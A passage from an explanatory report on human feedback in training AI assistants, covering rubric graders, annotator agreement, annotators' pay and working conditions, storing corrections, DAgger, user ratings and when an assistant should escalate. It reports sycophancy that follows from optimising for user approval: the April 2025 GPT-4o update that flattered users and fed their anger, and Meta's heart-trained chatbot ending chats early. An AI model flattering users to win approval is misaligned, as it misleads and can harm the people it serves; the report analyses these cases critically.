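Human reviewers then improved it further. Professional assessors read 674 of the agent's answers, and the team turned the recurring faults into 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had confused the inviter with the invited friend. They kept the ten that the agent failed often, and more often than staff did. Using these checks, along with a penalty for missing the customer's need, instead of a general score for following the rules lowered the share of flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The agent also answered more often. (The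 two changes came together, so nobody can say how much the checks contributed alone.)

In a final live test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without staff, up from 63.3% with the old scripted bot. Customers also came back within 48 hours less often, so the agent probably wasn't just ending conversations without solving their problems.

### Where AI graders have taken over

By 2026 AI had replaced people in many of the steps above. In rubric training, a language model normally checks answers against the criteria, since the assistant may produce far more answers than people could read. Sometimes AI writes the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria from reference answers for each question in medicine and science, because rubrics by human experts were scarce and expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026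 survey, finds uses for rubrics even where a computer can check the final answer, since rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

People now tend to supply fewer judgements, at points where each has more influence. In the referral project, people's annotations calibrated the AI judges, the assessors' 674 reviews shaped the reward for training on 4,270 past conversations, and experts checked a sample of live conversations before the company relied on the agent. This saves a lot of labour, but a misunderstanding in one check affects every answer the grader marks.

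Developers can't always be sure that people write the labels they still assign to people. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that several contractors who reviewed prompts for ChatGPT lost the work after using AI tools to do it. The client was paying for judgement independent of the models, and an AI-written label may return a model's errors to the training data.

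### When annotators disagree

Developers check whether a set of labels is reliable by having two annotators label the same items separately. Suppose two people read the same 100 messages to the shop and mark each as billing or not billing. One marks 30 as billing and the other marks 29, and they agree on the label for 85 of the messages.

| | Second: billing | Second: not billing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
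| First: billing | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| First: not billing | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

An agreement rate of 85% sounds high, but they would often have agreed by luck. If each had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have said "billing" for 0.30 × 0.29 = 8.7% of messages and "not billing" for 0.70 × 0.71 = 49.7%, a total of 58.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

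kappa = (0.85 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. If two annotators each mark five of 100 messages as billing but pick completely different ones, they still agree on 90 messages. Their kappa is about −0.05, which correctly suggests that the billing labels are useless.

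Problems with the categories often cause low agreement between annotators, though carelessness may too. One customer in the banking dialogues asked to close a savings account and move the balance to a checking account, which fits two intents equally well. Another wrote "I need to make a deposit like now", and an annotator needs the rest of the conversation to tell what that customer wants. BANKING77's intents partly overlap, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes published criticism of the accuracy of some of its labels. Allowing two labels or showing annotators more of the conversation might fix these problems, but telling them to concentrate wouldn't.

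When annotators compare answers, their disagreement can also reflect real differences in what people want. If 73% of them prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher. Everyone may find A slightly better, with some noise in their choices, or 27% may firmly want shorter answers and choose B every time. The score gap is the same in both cases, and an assistant trained on these scores will tend to give everybody the longer answer. Developers can tell the two cases apart by showing the same people several similar pairs, but only if they record who chose what.

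### Who does the work, and for how much

Two groups of people do this work in 2026. Firms such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI (through its platform Outlier) recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers as contractors. Outsourcing companies hire staff, often in poorer countries, to label images and check transcripts. Sama, which had a large office in Nairobi, was one of the best known.

Annotators' pay varies enormously. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the best-paid work. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) gives Outlier's advertised rates, which the Yale researcher Julián Posada collected. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama worker, identified as Grace, for *How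 AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*.

| Workers | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists at Surge | up to $1,000 an hour | Slashdot |
| Professionals at Mercor | $20–185 an hour | Slashdot |
| US doctors at Outlier | up to $180 an hour | Infobae |
| US data workers surveyed | median $15 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania at Outlier | up to $12.50 an hour | Infobae |
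| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines at Outlier | up to $7.50 an hour | Infobae |
| Grace, at Sama in Nairobi | about $230 a month before tax | Arends |

Grace's pay comes to roughly $1.30 an hour if she worked five eight-hour nights a week. Advertised hourly rates overstate what contractors take home, because much of their time may be unpaid. Two-thirds of the American workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Rates can also fall without warning. Infobae describes a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

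### Surveillance and sudden endings

Many of these workers install software that monitors them. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers on Outlier, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, as well as repeated face checks, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". The company says it disclosed its practices and obtained consent, uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and leaves it to workers to switch on the tool that records screen activity, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

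Mercor similarly says that its time-tracking software stops contractors cutting corners. Its spokeswoman said the company had caught some using AI to rate AI answers, Futurism reports. The concern is reasonable, since an annotator can easily paste a task into a chatbot, but addressing it doesn't obviously require recording every keystroke.

The work can also end suddenly. 凤凰网 reports on a writer called Katya, who joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and rubrics for a Mercor client whose name they never learned. The project paused after two days and a manager cancelled it a few days later, while Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an extract published by Longreads (2026), counts seven projects on four platforms that hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice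 as possible when these projects change".

The largest contract to end that year was Sama's with Meta. Sama's annotators labelled videos from Meta's smart glasses to teach Meta's AI to interpret images. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that the annotators had seen people undressing and having sex in the videos. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Grace told Arends that managers had blamed the newspaper story and tried to find out who had talked.

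In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama said Meta had never told it of any such failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta wanted to stop workers talking about what they reviewed, and Meta didn't address that allegation. The story plausibly led to the cancellation, given the timing and Meta's statement that it had paused the work to look into the claims. It is harder to tell from outside whether Meta was reacting to a breach of its users' privacy or to the breach becoming public.

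Sama said in The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) that its staff received living wages, full benefits and counselling from licensed practitioners. Grace said her pay was "something" but not enough, and that she didn't trust counsellors who spent lunch with senior managers. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits.

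The expert platforms also face lawsuits. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, while denying they broke the law. As of 17 November, the judge hadn't ruled on final approval. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor wrongly treats employees as independent contractors. The claim rests partly on allegations that Mercor sets their rates and controls their hours.

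### Do time limits and unclear criteria make labels worse?

In a survey of American workers, more than half of those who had an estimated time for their tasks thought it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. A communications expert interviewed by bianet described a client that cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. The expert also said that the rubrics kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

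Pay schemes can add to the pressure. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte* reports a 20-minute limit on Outlier tasks, after which the $20 hourly rate halves. The researcher Thomas Le Bonniec told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. An annotator working alone would have to finish a task about every seven minutes for the full 24 hours, or work much faster to leave time for sleep, and would be unlikely to read every answer carefully.

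Still, these are workers' own accounts of how accurate they could be, not measurements of their labels. Platforms also have later reviewers who may catch hurried work, as they did on Katya's project. A platform could test the effect directly and fairly cheaply by giving similar annotators the same tasks under short and generous time limits, with a vague rubric and a clear one, and comparing their labels with answers that experts had agreed on in advance. The results would show which kinds of task suffer and by how much. Until a platform publishes such a test, it seems likely that rushing lowers quality on tasks that require checking facts, but this is much less certain for quick jobs such as marking a message as billing.

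## What becomes of users' reactions and supervisors' corrections?

Once an assistant is in use, it receives feedback every day without anyone paying annotators. Customers click ratings, rephrase their questions or give up, and supervisors correct mistakes as part of their job. How much this feedback improves later answers depends partly on where it is stored, because some places are much quicker and safer than others.

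### Four places to keep a correction

In the coffee machine case, the supervisor's correction was that a faulty item gets a full refund, with no restocking fee. The shop can keep this correction in the current conversation, in standing instructions or a memory, in the knowledge base, or in the model's weights.

The conversation is the quickest. The supervisor types the correction and the assistant's next proposal is $180, but only this customer benefits.

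Standing instructions, such as the shop's refund policy, apply to every later conversation, so the assistant may apply a new instruction where it doesn't belong. For example, an instruction to waive the fee for faulty items might lead it to waive the fee for anyone who mentions a scratch. A memory holds similar text, but for one user or one type of case. Tablan and colleagues' agent, for example, writes such rules after a conversation.

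A shop with thousands of products would keep most of its rules in a knowledge base. Editing the article on coffee machines affects only the conversations in which the assistant finds that article. A bad edit therefore does less damage, but when a wrong rule is corrected there, it may remain in the article about kettles.

Changing the weights usually takes longest, because the developer has to train, test and release a new version of the model. The model may learn something more general, such as recognising a fault that the customer describes without calling it one. But training adjusts the same weights that produce every other answer, so the assistant might also start offering refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The developer can't delete just one lesson from the weights afterwards, and has to either train again or go back to an older version, losing whatever else the new one had learned.

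| Place | Takes effect | Reaches | To undo it | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | at once | one customer | ends by itself | almost none |
| Standing instructions or memory | from the next conversation | every customer, or one user | restore the old text | the assistant applies it too widely, or it clashes with another line |
| Knowledge base | usually the same day | conversations that use the article | restore the old article | other articles still contradict it |
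| Model's weights | hours to months | every conversation, on any subject | return to an older version or retrain | changes in unrelated behaviour |

A rule like the restocking fee belongs in text, because the shop may change it next year. Training makes more sense for skills that are hard to put into a sentence.

OpenAI made corrections in two of these places in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT far too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Training new weights would presumably have taken longer than restoring existing ones.

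### Saving failures as tests

A later change can accidentally undo a correction, wherever the shop stores it. Somebody might shorten the policy and drop the sentence about faulty items, or the AI company might release a new model that responds differently to that sentence. To guard against this, the shop can save the failure and the right outcome as a regression test, which a program reruns whenever anything changes.

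For the coffee machine, the shop would save the customer's messages and the order record, and note that the assistant should propose $180. Before a new policy or model goes live, the program replays the messages and checks the amount. The shop should also save a contrasting case, in which the customer simply no longer wants the machine and $153 is right, because otherwise an assistant that never charged the fee would pass.

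A single pass is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the assistant still deducts the fee in 10% of runs, one run will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The shop also has to keep these test cases out of the training data, or the assistant may pass because it has learned the answers.

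Over time the shop builds a collection of its own past mistakes, which is probably more useful to it than any public benchmark. But the collection only covers failures somebody noticed and wrote down.

### Why an assistant learns more from its own mistakes

If the shop does decide to train the model, it could collect polished examples in which an experienced employee handles refunds from start to finish. Or it could let the assistant handle the refunds and have the employee mark what it should have done at each step. Corrected runs are messier, but the model usually learns more from them.

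A good employee rarely gets into the situations that follow a mistake. If the employee always opens the right order, no example of their work shows what to do after opening the wrong one. An assistant trained on those examples will occasionally open the wrong order and then have nothing to imitate. This makes it more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training examples.

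Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how quickly such mistakes can add up. Call the number of steps in a task T and the learner's error rate per step ε. If the learner has copied demonstrations, and ε is its error rate in the situations the expert met, the expected extra cost compared with the expert is at most:

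T²ε

If ε is instead the learner's error rate in the situations that its own actions lead to, the limit is:

uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert chooses every action after it. When the cost is the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1.

With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the limit for copied demonstrations is 20² × 0.01 = 4 mistakes, and the other limit is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mistakes. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the limits to 16 and 0.4 mistakes.

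A learner that errs on 1% of steps along the expert's path can average four mistakes in a 20-step task if all those errors come at the start. Suppose it gets the first step wrong 20% of the time but never errs on the other 19 while it stays on the expert's path. Its average error rate on that path is 1%. If a wrong first step causes it to get every later step wrong too, it makes 20 mistakes in a fifth of its attempts, or 4 per attempt on average. The average is lower when the errors are spread out. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the previous one, and its formula gives about 1.9 mistakes over 20 steps.

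Their method for reaching the lower limit is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first copies demonstrations, then attempts the task itself while the expert records the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The training program adds these records to all the earlier examples and trains a new version, which makes the next round of attempts. After enough rounds, at least one version has an expected extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task.

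The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert can recover cheaply from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again. An agent that has paid the wrong person may be in this position.
- Some model of the type being trained can reach the 1% error rate across all the situations that successive versions got into. These may well be harder than the expert's, so this can be a lot to ask.
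- The measure of error used in training has a convenient mathematical shape (strong convexity), which training a neural network generally lacks.
- Each round supplies unlimited attempts. A version of the proof for limited attempts needs more rounds.

Both formulas are also upper limits, so they don't predict how many mistakes a particular assistant will make. But the effect does appear in practice. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a person steered a kart around a track in a racing game. A learner that only copied the person kept falling off the track, however many laps it had to copy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them.

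*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found the same problem in language-model agents, whose situations became less and less like the expert's as a task went on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents on 2,338 software tasks. Either the agent or a stronger model, chosen at random, acted at each turn. The stronger model acted less often as training went on, but it recorded what it would have done at every turn. On a test of 466 real software problems, the agent trained this way with 4 billion weights solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% for an agent trained to copy demonstrations. With 8 billion weights, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

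People can't easily take the stronger model's place, because DAgger requires a label for every step, including those the learner got right. A supervisor at the shop reacts only to what looks wrong, so a step that gets no reaction may have been right, or nobody may have been looking. The shop could make better use of corrections and takeovers if supervisors also confirmed some of the good steps.

### What users reveal on purpose and by accident

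Users far outnumber supervisors, but their reactions are harder to interpret. An explicit rating is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-down. An implicit signal is something a user does for other reasons that also hints at what they thought of the answer. Rephrasing a question suggests that the first answer missed the point. Editing a draft before sending it is more informative, since the changes show what the user wanted instead. Leaving is very ambiguous, because users close the chat both when the problem is solved and when they give up.

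Users rarely give explicit ratings. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users are willing to give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of its messages.

Implicit signals are much more common than explicit ones. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations message by message and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They sorted the negative feedback into rephrasing, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT, and it found dissatisfaction in more of them (13,582) than satisfaction (5,447).

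Software often misreads users' reactions. When Liu and colleagues asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort users' messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither, it matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Even sincere thanks can mislead, because some users in their data praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

### How a few raters can reverse a comparison

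Suppose the shop tries two versions of its assistant on 10,000 customers each. Version A is brisk and accurate, while version B is warmer but gets more refunds wrong. A tenth of the customers enjoy chatting, and 10% of those leave a rating. The others only want a refund, and 1% of them leave one.

| | Customers per version | Ratings per version | Approve of A | Approve of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
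| Enjoy chatting | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 90% |
| Just want the refund | 9,000 | 90 | 80% | 60% |
| All customers | 10,000 | | 76% | 63% |
| All raters | | 190 | 59% | 76% |

Version A pleases 76% of a shop's customers, and version B pleases 63%. But A receives 112 thumbs-up out of 190 ratings, and B receives 144 out of 190. Going by these ratings, the shop would pick the worse version, because a tenth of its customers gave more than half of them.

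Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't help, because the percentages would stay the same and the shop would only become more confident in the wrong answer. If the shop knows which group each rating came from, it can weight the groups by their share of customers, which recovers the true 76% and 63% here. That works only if the people who rate are typical of their group. Asking a random sample of customers, and following up with those who don't reply, is slower but safer.

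Meta's experiment shows what can happen when a company trains on such ratings. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much this reward counted alongside those for helpfulness and safety. Finally, they ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the results.

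| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions of Meta's chatbot were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. A reward model trained on annotators' choices scored them as noticeably less helpful, while the 28% increase in hearts amounted to only 28 extra per 100,000 messages, because just 0.1% of messages had received one to begin with.

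The signal has some value. Users whose first day with the chatbot included a higher share of hearts were more likely to still be using it in their second week. The reward model's scores also closely tracked the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, which seems right.

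### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The next update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

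In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour depends on how the developer weights its various rewards. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal from users' ratings had seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the company thinks their ratings probably made the shift towards flattery worse. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the problem, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

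In OpenAI's usual checks before release, the model did well on stored test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users to please them, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it released the update.

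The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model trained to please people who click will tend to score well on a test that counts their clicks. An expert who asks whether an answer is honest provides a more independent check.

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). By late Tuesday OpenAI had returned all users to an older version.

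In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later it announced that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and made-up facts as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

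Later reporting suggests that the thumbs data was only part of the explanation. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the model but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits and delusion* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become a decisive measure of success, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons.

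The model had also been flattering people before the update. In March, Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same investigation. Altman blamed "the last couple" of updates. So the thumbs reward probably worsened an existing tendency. OpenAI hasn't said how the model behaves with only that reward removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

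Many users remained attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI tried to withdraw it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, then retired it on 13 February 2026. By then, 13 lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides, breakdowns and at least one killing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* notes that the reports linking the model to such events don't establish that it caused them. It also cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5, the replacement, gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions.

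### Is users' feedback too noisy to train on?

Clicks contain very little information, so several teams have tried using what people write instead. If a user complains that an answer lacked detail, a developer can produce a more detailed answer and train the model to give it the first time. Liu and colleagues tested this on two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request and the complaint or from the request alone. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations for each setting.

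GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users. Each cell below gives the score after training on answers written without the complaint, then the score after training on answers written with it.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
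| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases but lowered the WildBench score every time, possibly because WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

Two other projects got better results. For one of them, *WildFeedback*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write an answer to match. They paired each new answer with the one that had drawn the complaint, and trained small models to prefer the new one. The full dataset has 20,281 pairs. Phi 3's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But the same model reached 32.5% after training on pairs that GPT-4 wrote and ranked without any user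 feedback, so most of the gain seems to have come from GPT-4's help. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with the pairs made without user feedback (40.6% against 39.4%).

The more convincing result comes from conversations with users whose data was not used in training. GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of LLaMA 3 and rated the version trained on user feedback better in 45.5% of cases and the other version better in 38.8%.

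In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues used the reply that had annoyed the user as the bad example. The model being trained then wrote the good example after seeing the complaint, so the method needed no answers from a stronger model. Over two rounds with about 11,000 complaints, a model with 7 billion weights rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. A similar method that used a reply generated by the model itself as the bad example, instead of the one that had annoyed the user, scored only 46.2. In a smaller trial, the score dropped to 37.9 with a method that used answers users had praised as good examples. Complaints about real answers appear to be more useful for training than praise, at least with these methods.

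In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) more directly challenged the finding that feedback is noisy. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and planted four types of error in them, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. Models then tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated user feedback. The larger of the two models, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when the feedback explained the solution. The smaller model gained more than 30 percentage points.

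They also tried vaguer feedback on part of the data. When the larger model was told only that something was wrong, much as with a thumbs-down, it fixed 89.7%. When it was told what the problem was but not how to solve it, it fixed 92.8%. So a bare complaint gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction.

With 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%. This figure is less reliable because an AI judge decided whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). A model that has read a complaint will also do better on a test of whether it addressed that complaint, even if the user was mistaken.

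Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger AI judge which answer was better overall. In cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should always have chosen that answer. For the larger model's answers, the judge did so in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real feedback. Judges seem to miss the same errors that models fail to fix by themselves, and to reward improvements in style instead.

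This could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred answers written using the complaint only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, but 48% when it was given the complaint too. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to prefer the answer that met the user's wishes until they gave it a checklist of those wishes. Judges' errors are a less complete explanation for the fall on WildBench, because GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where using the complaints mostly helped. They might still account for some of it, since judges probably miss more on harder questions.

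For the most part, though, these experiments answer different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed, without training a model, that feedback helps a model repair its current answer, which is a reason to use a correction within the conversation. Liu and colleagues asked whether the next user should receive the repaired answer from the start, and often that user shouldn't. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction improves that person's recipe, but a model trained on it may start giving everyone vegan pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, it kept only 47.9%.

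Liu and colleagues didn't filter their data this way, which may be why training on it did harm. A researcher could test this by repeating their experiment with and without the filter and having people who know the subject grade the answers.

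## When should an assistant stop and ask for help?

A supervisor can correct a mistake only if the case reaches them. The imaginary shop has a fixed rule that every refund above $100 waits for approval. The rule is easy to understand, but under it the supervisor sees many large refunds that are obviously right and none of the small ones that are wrong. An assistant that could estimate how likely it is to be right might choose better which cases to send, by weighing the disruption of interrupting someone against the harm a mistake would do.

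### The basic rule

Suppose a proposed refund is right with probability p. A wrong refund costs the shop C on average, counting the money, the complaint and the time spent fixing it. A human review costs L, mostly in staff time. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer.

If the assistant acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it asks, the cost is L. So it should ask when:

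(1 − p) × C > L, or equivalently p < 1 − L/C

If a mistake costs $40 (C) and a review costs $6 (L), the threshold is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. An assistant that is 90% likely to be right should go ahead, because the expected cost of a mistake is $4, less than the $6 for a review. At 80% the expected cost is $8, so asking saves $2.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the assistant's estimate of p is accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it makes little sense to use the same one for every kind of action. If a mistake costs $400, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 98.5% likely to be right. If a mistake costs less than $6, it should never ask.

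### Wrong estimates and fallible reviewers

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose the assistant reports a confidence of 0.9 on a group of refunds but gets only 80% of them right. It estimates an expected loss of $4 per refund, less than the $6 price of a review, so it acts alone. The true expected loss is $8. Over 1,000 such refunds it makes 200 mistakes instead of the predicted 100, and the shop loses $2,000 more than it would have spent on reviews. Too little confidence also costs money. An assistant that reports 0.8 but is right 90% of the time spends $6 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $4.

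An assistant that always overstates its chances by ten percentage points asks for help only when the true probability is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 0.85, it acts when it should ask, which costs the shop up to $4 per refund. Outside that range the bias does no harm, because the decision is the same. If the shop has measured the bias, it can compensate by requiring a reported confidence of 0.95, but this works only if the bias is about the same for every kind of request.

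Now suppose the reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong. Asking then costs $6 for the review plus 0.05 × $40 = $2 for the reviewer's mistakes, or $8 in total. With q for the reviewer's chance of being right, the rule becomes:

p < q − L/C = 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derived this formula for a small model deciding whether to hand its work to a larger one, but the arithmetic is the same if the helper is a person. The formula assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every case. A supervisor is probably less accurate on the cases an assistant escalates, since those tend to be harder. If the supervisor gets only 80% of them right, the threshold falls to 0.65.

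The rule also changes partway through a task. If finishing would cost another $2 in computing, stopping now saves that money, so the threshold rises by 2/40, from 0.80 back to 0.85. But the next few steps may show whether the assistant is on the right track, which is a reason to continue a little longer. Shaikh worked out the best policy with both effects included and proved a limit on how much an assistant can lose by using imperfect estimates, which depends on how badly calibrated the estimates are. Shaikh concludes that developers gain more from improving calibration than from refining the decision rule.

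### Signs that an assistant is stuck

Nobody can read p off a dial, so developers rely on signals that something may be wrong.

| Signal | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | doubts about a particular answer | confident mistakes pass |
| Missing information | gaps that more thought can't fill | the assistant may not notice the gap, or the gap may not matter |
| Repeated failure | an approach that isn't working | wrong actions often go through without an error |
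| Time or step limit | endless searching | quick mistakes pass, and slow but successful work gets interrupted |
| Irreversible action | expensive mistakes | cheap mistakes can add up |

An irreversible action is a reason to ask because it raises C, even if the assistant is no more likely than usual to be wrong. It is also the easiest signal to implement, because a developer can list the tools that delete data or send money. The other four signals are all evidence about p.

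Missing information is often the most useful of these, because the assistant then knows what to ask. If the customer hasn't mentioned that the coffee machine leaks, the assistant can't work out whether to refund $153 or $180, however long it thinks. One question to the customer would settle it and take less effort than a review.

Extra effort can make results worse. A research team at Tencent and Tsinghua University gave search agents 211 tasks with ambiguous points, such as a description that fits two people. Repeated searching often did worse than guessing, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. An agent that picks the wrong person early can search flawlessly afterwards and still miss the answer. The best of 11 models got 43.1% of the tasks right without a warning about the ambiguity.

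But many gaps don't matter, and an agent that asks about them interrupts someone unnecessarily. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from long tasks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions affected the outcome. They sorted the altered tasks into "outcome-critical", "divergent" and "benign".

### Counting failures

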